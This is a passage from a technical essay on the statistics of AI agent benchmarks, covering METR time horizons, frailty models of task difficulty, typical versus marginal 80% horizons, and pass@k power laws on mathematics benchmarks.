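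The result for measured human times raises the most serious doubt. According to Nguyen and Fithian, an expert supplied the human times for 29% of the tasks in the newer release. If nothing else changed, losing that many tasks would widen the intervals by only about a fifth, and most of the nine would still have been below one. The estimates probably moved as well. Over all eligible models, the median shift is 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only.

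Both subsets give larger shifts than the whole, which is strange even though these medians come from slightly different sets of models. The two kinds of tasks may differ in difficulty at the same recorded length, in which case combining them would create extra agreement between runs. Zhao mentions changes in the mix of tasks and timing errors as possible explanations but establishes neither.

### Correlated runs, selective reruns and timing errors

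The test counts any agreement between runs of the same task as a difference between tasks. If the runs agree for another reason, such as a server problem that makes several runs launched together fail, the estimated shift is too small and the hazard can seem to rise when it doesn't. In a calculation with a true shift of 0.5, Zhao finds that a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task lowers the estimate to 0.37.

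Comparing only runs from different batches avoids this problem. Zhao assigns runs to batches by their start times, starting a new batch after a gap of an hour. Runs in the same batch did not agree noticeably more often than runs in different batches, but this check would usually miss a modest effect. In simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

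For the strongest models in the newer release, the data rule out correlation within batches as an explanation for the whole result. The correlation would have to be at least 0.26, and the upper end of its interval is 0.07. In the older release, the interval is too wide to rule this out, so the conclusion there depends mostly on results from different batches. Those results could also be wrong if something other than the task affected several batches in the same way.

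Less random agents also produce smaller shifts. If an agent took the same actions every time it ran a task, all its runs would agree, pass^2 would equal the single-run success rate, and the estimated shift would be zero. In the frailty model, a shift of zero means an infinitely steep rise in the hazard. A developer could reduce the estimated shift just by making the agent's choices less random, without changing which actions it is most likely to take.

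Selective reruns can also bias the test, because it can use only tasks that an agent attempted at least twice. If researchers repeat harder tasks more often when those tasks are long, the analyzed tasks no longer have the same mix of difficulties at every length. In two examples of this, Zhao obtains shifts of 1.14 and 1.73 when the correct value is 1. Both errors would hide a rising hazard, but other patterns of selection could have the opposite effect. Readers can't tell from the run results alone which tasks researchers chose to repeat.

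Cleaning the data by removing tasks that all models or no models solve causes similar trouble. Such tasks are more common at some lengths than at others, and runs agree most on them. In Zhao's simulations, removing them raised the estimated shift by 0.15 to 0.32.

Errors in human times can also make the shift too large. If recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the extreme ones tend to be exaggerated, as METR suspects of its longest times. Two tasks that are one doubling apart on the recorded scale are then, on average, less than one doubling apart in reality, so the pass^2 curve shifts further on the recorded scale than on the true one. Zhao finds that errors of a plausible size inflate the shift by 6% to 11%, which makes a rising hazard harder to detect.

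A second kind of error leaves the shift unchanged. It occurs when an expert assigns "one hour" to a group of tasks whose true times vary around an hour, so the recorded time is correct on average for that group. METR's data probably contain both kinds of error. Zhao tried correcting for the first kind, which lowered the median shift of the strongest models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one. This correction is too large if some of the errors are of the second kind.

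The log-logistic curve is another assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian find that success does not follow it closely at every task length. When Zhao replaced it with a more flexible curve, every interval included 1 and was too wide to be informative.

A check with three runs partly supports the frailty model. If pass^2 is the single-run curve moved by 1/κ, pass^3 should be the same curve moved by 1.58/κ, because tripling equals 1.58 doublings. The estimates of κ from these two shifts differed significantly for five of 20 models in the newer release and three of 31 in the older one. Among the strongest models, only one in the newer release failed the check. But agreement between the estimates can't rule out correlated runs or selective reruns.

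### What a rising hazard could mean

If the estimates are right, a single-task κ above 1 could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they work through a task. Their mistakes might accumulate, or they might lose track of their instructions. This interpretation again assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

Without that assumption, κ describes only how quickly difficulty increases from shorter tasks to longer ones. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on a one-hour task. Its chance on a two-hour task of the same frailty is 81% if κ = 1, the same as for two one-hour tasks in a row, and 74% if κ = 1.5. The extra risk could be present from the first minute. For example, the longer task might require the agent to understand a larger program before changing anything. A skilled person might need only twice as long for this task, while the agent's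 risk of failure almost triples. The agent's hazard could then be constant, or even fall, during the task.

Uneven steps can produce a small shift even without any trend in difficulty. In the earlier example of randomly placed hard steps (each step's success chance is 0.5 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0.99), the single-run curve is 0.941ⁿ. Repeated runs of a task have the same hard steps, so the average chance of succeeding twice at a step is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.99² = 0.907, and pass^2 is 0.907ⁿ. Succeeding twice on a ten-step task is then about as likely as succeeding once on a 16-step task. This is a shift of 0.68 of a doubling, which would correspond to κ = 1.47 in the frailty model.

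Yet late steps in this example are no harder than early ones, and long tasks are no harder per step than short ones. The frailty model gives the wrong answer because it assumes that difficulty has the same spread at every task length. When hard steps are placed at random, a short task may have an unusually high or low share of them, but a long task tends to have close to the average share.

In the same example, the horizon for four straight successes is 2.28 times shorter than the horizon for a single success, close to the ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 that Merlet Echavarría found in METR's data. The match is partly luck, since the example's step success rates were not fitted to any data. But differences in the number of hard steps per task can alone produce a shift of the size seen in METR's runs. To distinguish this from a hazard that really rises, researchers would need to run the same task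 at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length.

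## The 80% time horizon: a typical task or a random one

An agent's repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, at least partly because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for the agent. "80% success on one-hour tasks" can therefore mean two things. Typical success is the agent's success rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length. Marginal success is the agent's average success rate over all one-hour tasks, which is also its chance of succeeding on one picked at random.

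### How far apart the two rates can be

The comparison is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, and an 80% rate has ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose that the difficulty of one-hour tasks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 on this scale, and that the success rate on a typical task, one of average difficulty, is 80%. A task one standard deviation easier has a success rate of 99%, and a task one standard deviation harder has 17%. The first rate is only 19 points higher than 80%, while the second is 63 points lower, because success rates can't exceed 100%. Averaged over the whole bell curve, the success rate is about 66%.

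| Typical success | Average with a standard deviation of 1.5 | Average with a standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% |

When difficulty is spread symmetrically, the success rates for a typical task and a random one agree at 50%, because an easier task's success rate is as far above 50% as an equally unusual harder task's is below it. Without that symmetry, the two rates can differ. If faults made a tenth of the tasks impossible and success rates on the rest were spread evenly around 50%, average success would be 45%.

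Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its success among tasks of the same relative difficulty follows METR's log-logistic curve with a slope β of 2. A standard deviation of 3 then corresponds to a factor of 4.5 in time, so a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for the agent as a typical 4.5-hour task. The typical 80% horizon is 60 minutes, but the marginal one is 28 minutes because average success reaches 80% only when typical success is 95%.

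### Why averaging flattens the curve

Let p be the agent's success rate on one task, and m the average of p over tasks of the same length. As the logarithm of task length increases, a logistic curve with slope β falls at a rate of βp(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over tasks is m(1 − m) − Var(p), so the averaged curve falls more slowly than a logistic curve with slope β would at the same success rate. Its slope in log-odds is

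$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = \beta\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}\right)$$

provided that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. The fraction in the brackets equals the correlation between two runs of a randomly chosen task, so the more closely repeated runs agree, the flatter the pooled curve is.

At the 50% horizon in the example, the fraction is 0.54, which lowers the slope from 2 to 0.92. Almost half of the two-hour tasks have a success rate below 10% or above 90%, and making those tasks slightly longer hardly changes their success rates. A pooled slope of 0.92 is in the range that METR's first published horizons imply, so METR's gentle curves are compatible with much steeper curves for tasks of equal relative difficulty.

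### A random difficulty for each task

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried to measure this spread with an item-response model. Such a model explains exam results by the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question, and it estimates both from all the answers together. For AI agents and tasks, the standard form with two parameters per task is

$$\text{log-odds of success} = a_i(\theta_j - b_i)$$

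where θⱼ is the ability of agent j and bᵢ is the difficulty of task i. The remaining parameter, aᵢ, is the task's discrimination, which determines how sharply success rises with ability. In Moss's version, average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and each task also has a random difficulty of its own. If agents keep failing a task that they should manage at its length, the model gives it a high random difficulty.

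Moss estimates that one standard deviation of this random difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long, so a task two standard deviations harder than average is as hard as a typical task about 23 times its length.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model gives an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one (the marginal horizon). METR had published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and overstate what agents can do on random ones by roughly a factor of ten.

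If all tasks had the same discrimination, a spread of 4.7 would separate Moss's two horizons by a factor of at most 3.7, but they differ by a factor of 26. The limit of 3.7 is 4.7 to the power 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in discrimination. Even a very able agent fails fairly often on tasks with low discrimination, so these tasks can keep the average success rate below 80% even at very short task lengths.

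The gap matters less for forecasts. If horizons grow exponentially, Moss's model predicts that the typical 80% horizon will reach one month in February 2029 and the marginal 80% horizon will reach it in October 2030. These dates are 20 months apart, which is about how long horizons take to grow 26-fold when they double every 4.3 months.

### What METR's fit measures

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, commented on Moss's post that METR's method is closer to marginal success. At any given length, the fit includes every run of every task, easy or hard. METR never calculates how difficult a task is for its length, so it can't single out tasks of typical difficulty. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed.

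Moss at first objected that a marginal horizon requires averaging over the random difficulties, which METR doesn't do. That step is necessary in a model that gives each task its own difficulty, but not in a regression on length alone, which is fitted to results that already mix tasks of different difficulty. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's horizons describe typical tasks, but the post's summary still includes it.

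A single log-logistic curve can also follow average success closely. In the example with a standard deviation of 3, a curve with the pooled slope of 0.92 predicts 79.3% success at the length where average success is 80%.

The size of the marginal horizon is still disputed. For the newest model in Moss's first version, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Kwa expects the true marginal horizon to lie between METR's figure and the typical one, because errors in the human times make METR's curves too flat. Barry calculated marginal horizons from his own item-response model, and for recent leading models they were about twice as long as METR's. He attributed part of the increase to his choice of data, which also raised his 50% horizons somewhat.

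Barry's METR note on modelling assumptions gives evidence against a marginal horizon as short as Moss's. One of its methods, local regression, directly estimates marginal success at each task length, mainly from tasks of similar length and without assuming a logistic curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the successor of Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, almost the same as METR's standard fit. Across all the reasonable methods in the note, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by about a factor of two. A true figure of around five minutes for Opus 4.5 would be hard to reconcile with these results.

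Moss argued in his defence that the marginal horizon is right if the recorded human times are right. He acknowledged that modelling the errors in those times with the public data would give results that depend heavily on prior assumptions, but he thought 80% horizons in general already depend heavily on them. AI coding assistants had chosen the priors for his own model.

### Timing errors that look like difficulty

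Suppose an agent's success depends only on how long a task really takes people. Researchers record two tasks as taking an hour, but one really takes 20 minutes and the other three hours. The agent does well on the first and badly on the second, so they look like an easy and a hard task of the same length. If researchers fit an item-response model that assumes recorded times are exact, the difference will be counted as random variation in difficulty.

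METR measured these errors by comparing several people's times on the same task, and researchers' estimates with measured times. A person's time on a single successful attempt is within a factor of three of the true length about 80% of the time. METR models the error in the natural logarithm of time as a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for one timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. On the same scale, Moss's spread of 4.7 is a standard deviation of 1.55. Variances add, so errors in estimated times could account for nearly half of the apparent variance in difficulty among tasks with estimated times (1.05² out of 1.55²). The share is about a quarter for tasks with one timed attempt, and smaller when several people complete the task. These shares are rough because Moss's spread is an average over tasks with both kinds of times.

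Such errors shorten the 80% horizon even if tasks of the same true length are equally hard. On such tasks, the agent with the two-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 2 has an 80% horizon of 60 minutes when the task times are exact. With errors as large as those in METR's estimates, its 80% horizon falls to 38 minutes, while its 50% horizon stays at two hours.

Both Moss and Barry knew of the problem. Moss used one spread for all tasks, while Barry treated tasks with measured times separately from those with estimated times and defined his horizons using only the measured ones. He suspected that this explained why Moss's marginal horizons were so much shorter than his own.

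Barry's definition suits someone who knows how long a task takes a person. A project manager who guesses the length will also make errors, perhaps as large as those METR's researchers make. For this manager, some of the extra spread in Moss's model is real uncertainty, even though it has nothing to do with the agent.

The best guess in METR's note is that correcting for timing errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but anything from no change to a 50% increase is plausible. For Opus 4.6, five methods give corrected figures between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. Despite this agreement, the correction is uncertain because it relies on extrapolation.

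AI results alone can't separate timing errors from real differences in difficulty, since both make agents do unexpectedly well or badly on a task. Having more people complete each task would help, because the variation in their times shows how large the timing errors are without using AI results.

### Lengths at which difficulty hardly rises

Even with exact times, an 80% horizon is hard to pin down if difficulty barely changes with length. METR and Moss assume that a task's difficulty for AI follows a straight line when human time is on a logarithmic axis. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape, using a flexible curve f that never falls and is the same for all AI models. Each task's difficulty is then the value of f at its human time, plus one random amount for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself.

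To get a success curve for a given AI model, they average over these random amounts:

$$p(t) = E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\theta)}}\right]$$

Here α is the model's ability, and θ, the difficulty of a random task of length t, is drawn from a bell curve centred on f. The resulting horizons are therefore marginal, meaning that they describe success on a random task of a given length rather than a typical one.

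The fitted f rises fairly steadily over most of the range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less additional ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason for the flat stretch is the overhead of reading instructions, which Kwa and colleagues found on short tasks.

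Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on families of tasks left out of the fit. Their estimates were better than those of a log-logistic fit with one slope for all AI models on all twelve scores they used, three of which measure the quality of horizons near the 80% level. Most of the gain came from AI models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the two fits were nearly the same for the strongest models. We can therefore learn little from the flat stretch about the 50% horizons of current models.

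A flat stretch in the success curve matters more for 80% horizons, which are several times shorter than 50% horizons. Suppose an agent succeeds on 82% of two-minute tasks and 78% of half-hour tasks, and its success rate falls steadily in between on a logarithmic time axis. Its 80% horizon is about 8 minutes, but an error of two percentage points in the success rates could move it to two minutes or half an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published 80% horizon of 15 minutes and Moss's figure of 21 minutes for a typical task both fall on the flat stretch, so the gap between them corresponds to very little difference in ability.

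Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the ability scores from their own model. After rescaling, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than METR's horizons matched the new horizons. So METR's fit seems to measure ability well even where it converts ability into minutes poorly. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could have other flat or steep stretches beyond the longest tasks in today's suite.

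### Pooling across kinds of work

Differences between kinds of work can be much larger than those between software tasks of the same length. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using results available in early 2025. The leading models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, science questions and mathematics contests. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where an agent reads a screen and operates a mouse. On one of these visual benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. The size of the gap is uncertain because Kwa and Cheng had only overall scores for that benchmark and used the slope of the curve from METR's software tasks.

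A study that mixed software and computer-use tasks would produce a horizon that describes neither kind. An agent might have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes on software and 2 minutes on computer use, with a slope of 1 on each. On a suite with equal numbers of both at every length, its pooled 50% horizon would be 14 minutes, but at that length it would succeed on 88% of the software tasks and 12% of the computer-use tasks. Its pooled 80% horizon would be about 76 seconds, compared with 25 minutes on software alone and 30 seconds on computer use alone.

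For some kinds of work, length hardly predicts success. On a test of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Kwa and Cheng calculate that its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. The 80% horizon would be a few minutes at most, hundreds of times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and Cheng suggest that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps, and they advise against using horizons for such tasks.

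The link between task length and AI success may also be weak in ordinary office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a range of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. METR measured a 50% horizon of 18 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from June 2024, which implies 17% success on tasks of an hour and a half if the slope is 1. The tasks and the standards for success both differ, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth for any particular job. For similar reasons, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on a collection of mathematical programming problems,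 treats both 50% and 80% horizons as summaries of one benchmark.

### Predicting success on one known task

A user with a particular task first needs its length on METR's scale, which is the time it would take a skilled person who is new to the project. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. AI models failed at it in all 30 runs. A maintainer who treated it as a five-minute task when comparing it with the horizon would have been far too optimistic about AI's chances.

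80% is a reasonable forecast for an agent's first attempt at a task if the task resembles METR's tasks, its length equals the agent's 80% horizon, and the user knows nothing else about it. It also works for planning a large batch of different tasks like this, about four in five of which should succeed. But it is a poor estimate of how reliable the agent will be on any one of them. With the standard deviation of 3 from the earlier example, half of the tasks at the marginal 80% horizon have a success rate above 95%, one in six has a rate below 50%, and only 16% have a rate between 70% and 90%.

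Agents succeed more often on tasks shorter than the horizon on average, but some of those tasks are still hard. The agent in that example has a marginal 80% horizon of 28 minutes. About one in 44 of its seven-minute tasks is at least two standard deviations harder than average for its length, and the agent succeeds on those at most 42% of the time. A user who can see that a task is unusually messy should expect a lower success rate than the horizon implies, but can't tell from the horizon how much lower.

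Trying the task once can be more informative than estimating the horizon more precisely. In the example, one success at the marginal 80% horizon raises the expected chance of success on the next attempt from 80% to 90%, and one failure lowers it to 40%. This assumes the runs are independent and the user can tell whether the agent succeeded.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If those proportions are taken at face value and the mixed tasks average a 50% success rate, a user who sees GPT-5 succeed once on one of these tasks can expect it to succeed on the same task again at least 83% of the time.

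## Many attempts at each mathematics problem

An agent that solves a problem only 1% of the time can still be useful if someone can check its answers, because it can try hundreds of times. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds (pass^k requires all k to succeed). If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of still having failed after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, so

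$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The chance that every attempt at a problem fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, just as success falls exponentially with the number of steps in the uniform-step model. The assumptions are safer here because each attempt starts from the same prompt with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas the steps of a task build on one another. Researchers can also run thousands of attempts at each problem, so they can measure each problem's curve as well as the pooled one.

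### Exponential curves with a power-law average

The best-documented example is in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed results from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024). Seven Pythia models, which are small and now old language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

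On each problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with k. But average success over the 128 problems follows a different rule:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When failures are rare, the left side is close to the failure rate (a 5% failure rate gives 0.051). The right side is a power law in k, so each doubling of k multiplies it by 2^(−b). The fitted exponent b rises with model size, from 0.194 to 0.370. The table shows pass@k for the fitted curves of the smallest and largest models, and for a single problem with p = 0.01.

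| Attempts | Pythia 70M, average | Pythia 12B, average | One problem with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 47% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 73% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 87% | 100% |

The plots for individual problems provide little evidence that the success curves are exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a problem's pass@k from its total number of successes, and when k is much smaller than 10,000, that estimate is almost exactly exponential whatever the total is. A better reason to expect exponential curves is that the attempts were independent by design.

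The average does follow a power law empirically, but the law can't hold for very small k. Ten attempts can solve at most ten times as many problems, on average, as one attempt, but the fitted curve for Pythia 70M rises 18-fold over that range, from 0.03% to 0.59%.

### An even spread of success rates

Laplace's urn calculation, with failures in place of successes, also gives a power law for repeated attempts. If p takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often across a large pool of problems, average failure after k attempts is

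$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

| Attempts | Average failure over the pool | Failure on a problem with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

The average success rate in this pool is 0.5, so treating all the problems as equally hard would underestimate the chance that all ten attempts fail by a factor of 93. Extra attempts help less when difficulty varies than they would if every problem had the average success rate. In a pool of long tasks, the same variation raises average success above what equal difficulty would predict, because completing a long task requires many successes in a row.

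After 100 attempts, the 1% of problems with p below 0.01 account for 64% of the average failure rate, and the 5% with p below 0.05 account for 99%.

### How the hardest problems set the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the density of problems near p = 0 is approximately Cp^(b−1), then for large k

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is a fixed number for any given b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero.

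*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the formula by substituting z = pk. The term (1 − p)^k becomes approximately e^(−z) for large k, and the density becomes a constant times z^(b−1) k^(1−b). Since dp = dz/k, there is another factor of 1/k. Together, the factors of k give k^(−b), multiplied by an integral that no longer depends on k.

After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any problem with p well above 1/k and failed any problem with p well below it. Average failure is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Doubling k halves this threshold, and b determines how many problems lie between the old and new thresholds.

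When b = 1, the problems' success rates are spread evenly near zero, so halving the threshold halves the share of problems below it. When b is below 1, the success rates cluster closer to zero. Once failures are rare, making ten times as many attempts removes only 57% of the remaining failures at Pythia 12B's exponent of 0.37, and would remove 36% at Pythia 70M's exponent of 0.194.

Some mixtures have too few problems with success rates near zero to produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the case in which the density of success rates p shrinks at least as fast as e^(−c/p) as p approaches zero, so the average failure rate after k attempts falls faster than any power of k.

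The theorem doesn't explain why a benchmark would have the right density. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to results with an interesting pattern. If so, the power law may reflect how people build and select benchmarks as much as it reflects language models.

### Fitting the success rates instead of the pooled curve

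The usual way to estimate b is to calculate average pass@k for many values of k, plot its negative logarithm against k on log-log axes, and fit a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p across problems and calculate the pooled curve from it.

The main difficulty is that the exponent depends on the problems for which the data are least informative. A model with p = 0.00002 on one problem and 0.00005 on another will probably fail all 10,000 attempts at each. The method groups all problems with no successes and looks for a distribution in which about the same share of problems has p below 1 in 10,000. The distribution also has an adjustable maximum, because these models' highest success rates were often only 1% to 10%.

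On the full Pythia data, the two methods gave similar exponents. To find out which was more accurate, Schaeffer and colleagues simulated data with a known exponent and gave each method only part of it. The new method's relative error was about ten times smaller, which they equate to needing 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. They could measure this gain only on simulated data, because nobody knows the true exponent for a real benchmark.

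Some of the same researchers later criticized both methods. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the straight-line fit treats estimates at different k as independent, although for any one problem they all come from the same count of successes. Plotting estimates at more values of k therefore adds no information.

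Fitting a line to results at small k can also give the wrong power law. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.45/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term is larger at first, so a line through the results at one and ten attempts predicts a failure rate of 0.2% at 1,000. The true rate is 1.3%, almost all of it from the second term.

The distributional method had a different flaw. It sorted problems into bins by success rate, and the fit gave too much weight to very hard problems, so its forecasts of pass@k at large k were consistently too low. Kazdan and colleagues replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which assumes p follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). They fit this model directly to the counts of successes. They also devoted more of their attempts to the problems with the fewest successes so far.

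Kazdan and colleagues tested the new method on MATH with a budget of 10,000 attempts for the whole benchmark, then compared its forecasts with results from 10,000 attempts per problem. Its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts per problem were closer to those results than the forecasts of either older method. They changed the statistical model and the choice of problems together, and acknowledge that they could not easily isolate the benefit of changing the choice of problems.

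### Forecasts beyond the number of attempts

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally can't determine pass@k for any k above n, however many problems the benchmark contains. Forecasting pass@k beyond n therefore requires an assumption about the distribution of p.

For example, suppose a researcher makes three attempts at each problem and gets zero, one, two and three successes on a quarter of the problems each. An even spread of p between 0 and 1 gives exactly these proportions. So does a pool in which half the problems have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. After 100 attempts, the average chance of having no success is 1% in the evenly spread pool and about 2 in 100 billion in the other. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts per problem, in which the average failure rate follows a power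 law in one pool and eventually declines exponentially in the other.

They also measured how much this matters for MATH, using the 10,000 attempts that two Llama 3 models had made at each of 128 problems. The table gives the range of average failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would fit the results from 16 or 64 attempts per problem, even if those results had no sampling noise.

| Model | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts | Rate from all 10,000 |
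|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |

Sixteen attempts per problem reveal very little about failure at 1,000 attempts, while 64 could in principle determine it to within a narrow range. The beta-binomial model, fitted to the results expected from 64 attempts, still misses that range for both models. It overestimates failure at 1,000 attempts by 33% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger one, so the true rates evidently do not follow a beta distribution exactly.

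### When one hard problem remains

A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so one of them has the lowest success rate above zero. Once the model has almost certainly solved all the easier ones, this problem alone determines how fast the average failure rate falls, and the curve becomes exponential.

Llama 3 70B's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show this clearly. In the data that Singh and Singh analyzed, the model solved one of 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. After 100 attempts, practically all of the average failure comes from that one problem:

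$$1 - \text{pass@}k \approx \frac{0.9987^k}{127}$$

The average failure rate is 0.7% at 100 attempts and 0.2% at 1,000, and after that it halves every 533 attempts. The beta-binomial forecast for 1,000 attempts is 0.001%, which is about 200 times too low because a smooth distribution fitted mostly to easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single very hard one.

A benchmark can still follow a power law for a while. If 128 problems have success rates spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest rate is 0.0039. The average chance that all 100 attempts at a problem fail is then 0.0097, close to the 0.0099 for a continuous spread. With 1,000 attempts, it is 0.00016, about a sixth of what the power law predicts.

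### Problems that the model can't solve

The theorem excludes the case where p is exactly zero on some problems. In that case, average failure can't fall below those problems' share of the benchmark. Suppose that 5% of problems are unsolvable and p is evenly spread between 0 and 1 on the rest. Average failure falls from 13.6% at 10 attempts to 5.9% at 100 and 5.1% at 1,000. A power law fitted only to the results at 10 and 100 attempts would have an exponent of 0.36, although the exponent for the solvable problems alone is 1.

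Each Llama 3 model failed all 10,000 attempts at two of the 128 MATH problems. Its success rate on those problems may not be zero, since a model that succeeds on 1 in 10,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of the same result. Kazdan and colleagues say they can't measure success rates below 1 in 10,000.

Newer models show a similar pattern on FrontierMath, a benchmark of much harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the most difficult tier in each of two runs, and eight in total. It therefore solved four problems both times. If the problems had been equally hard, the two runs would have shared fewer than one solved problem on average. The runs used different software around the model, so they were not exact repetitions.

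Further attempts also had limited benefit for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes how a researcher chose ten problems that the model had not solved in earlier runs and gave it 100 more attempts at each, all of which failed. These 1,000 failures imply that the average success rate on the ten problems was very probably below 0.3%, though not necessarily zero. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once by October 2025.

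Any such limit applies to particular models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a pass@10 of 38% for GPT-5.4 on the most difficult tier. One of its ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before.

Lucky guesses can hide a floor. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have p = 0.001 on every problem. In 1,024 attempts, it would have a 64% chance of getting a given answer right at least once. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with that many attempts. To guard against lucky guesses, it had GPT-5 review the models' reasoning on AIME problems alongside human-written solutions.

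## Experiments that hold step difficulty fixed

Researchers can remove most of the unevenness between steps by building tasks out of one repeated operation. Under the uniform-step model, success on such tasks would fall exponentially with length. In several experiments it falls faster than that, as if the hazard rose with length, whereas METR's pooled curves look as if the hazard fell.

### A running total

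Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the model only has to repeat the same operation.

The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its average step success rate over those turns was below 95.5%. At a constant 99%, its chance of an error-free run would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

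The accuracy of individual turns also fell during a run. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Their measure includes turns after the first error, so it is not the hazard.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share of errors among them. After 100 turns of correct answers, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so a long history lowers accuracy even without errors. Adding errors to the history lowered it further. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a series of mistakes with more mistakes. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the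 history still lowered their accuracy.

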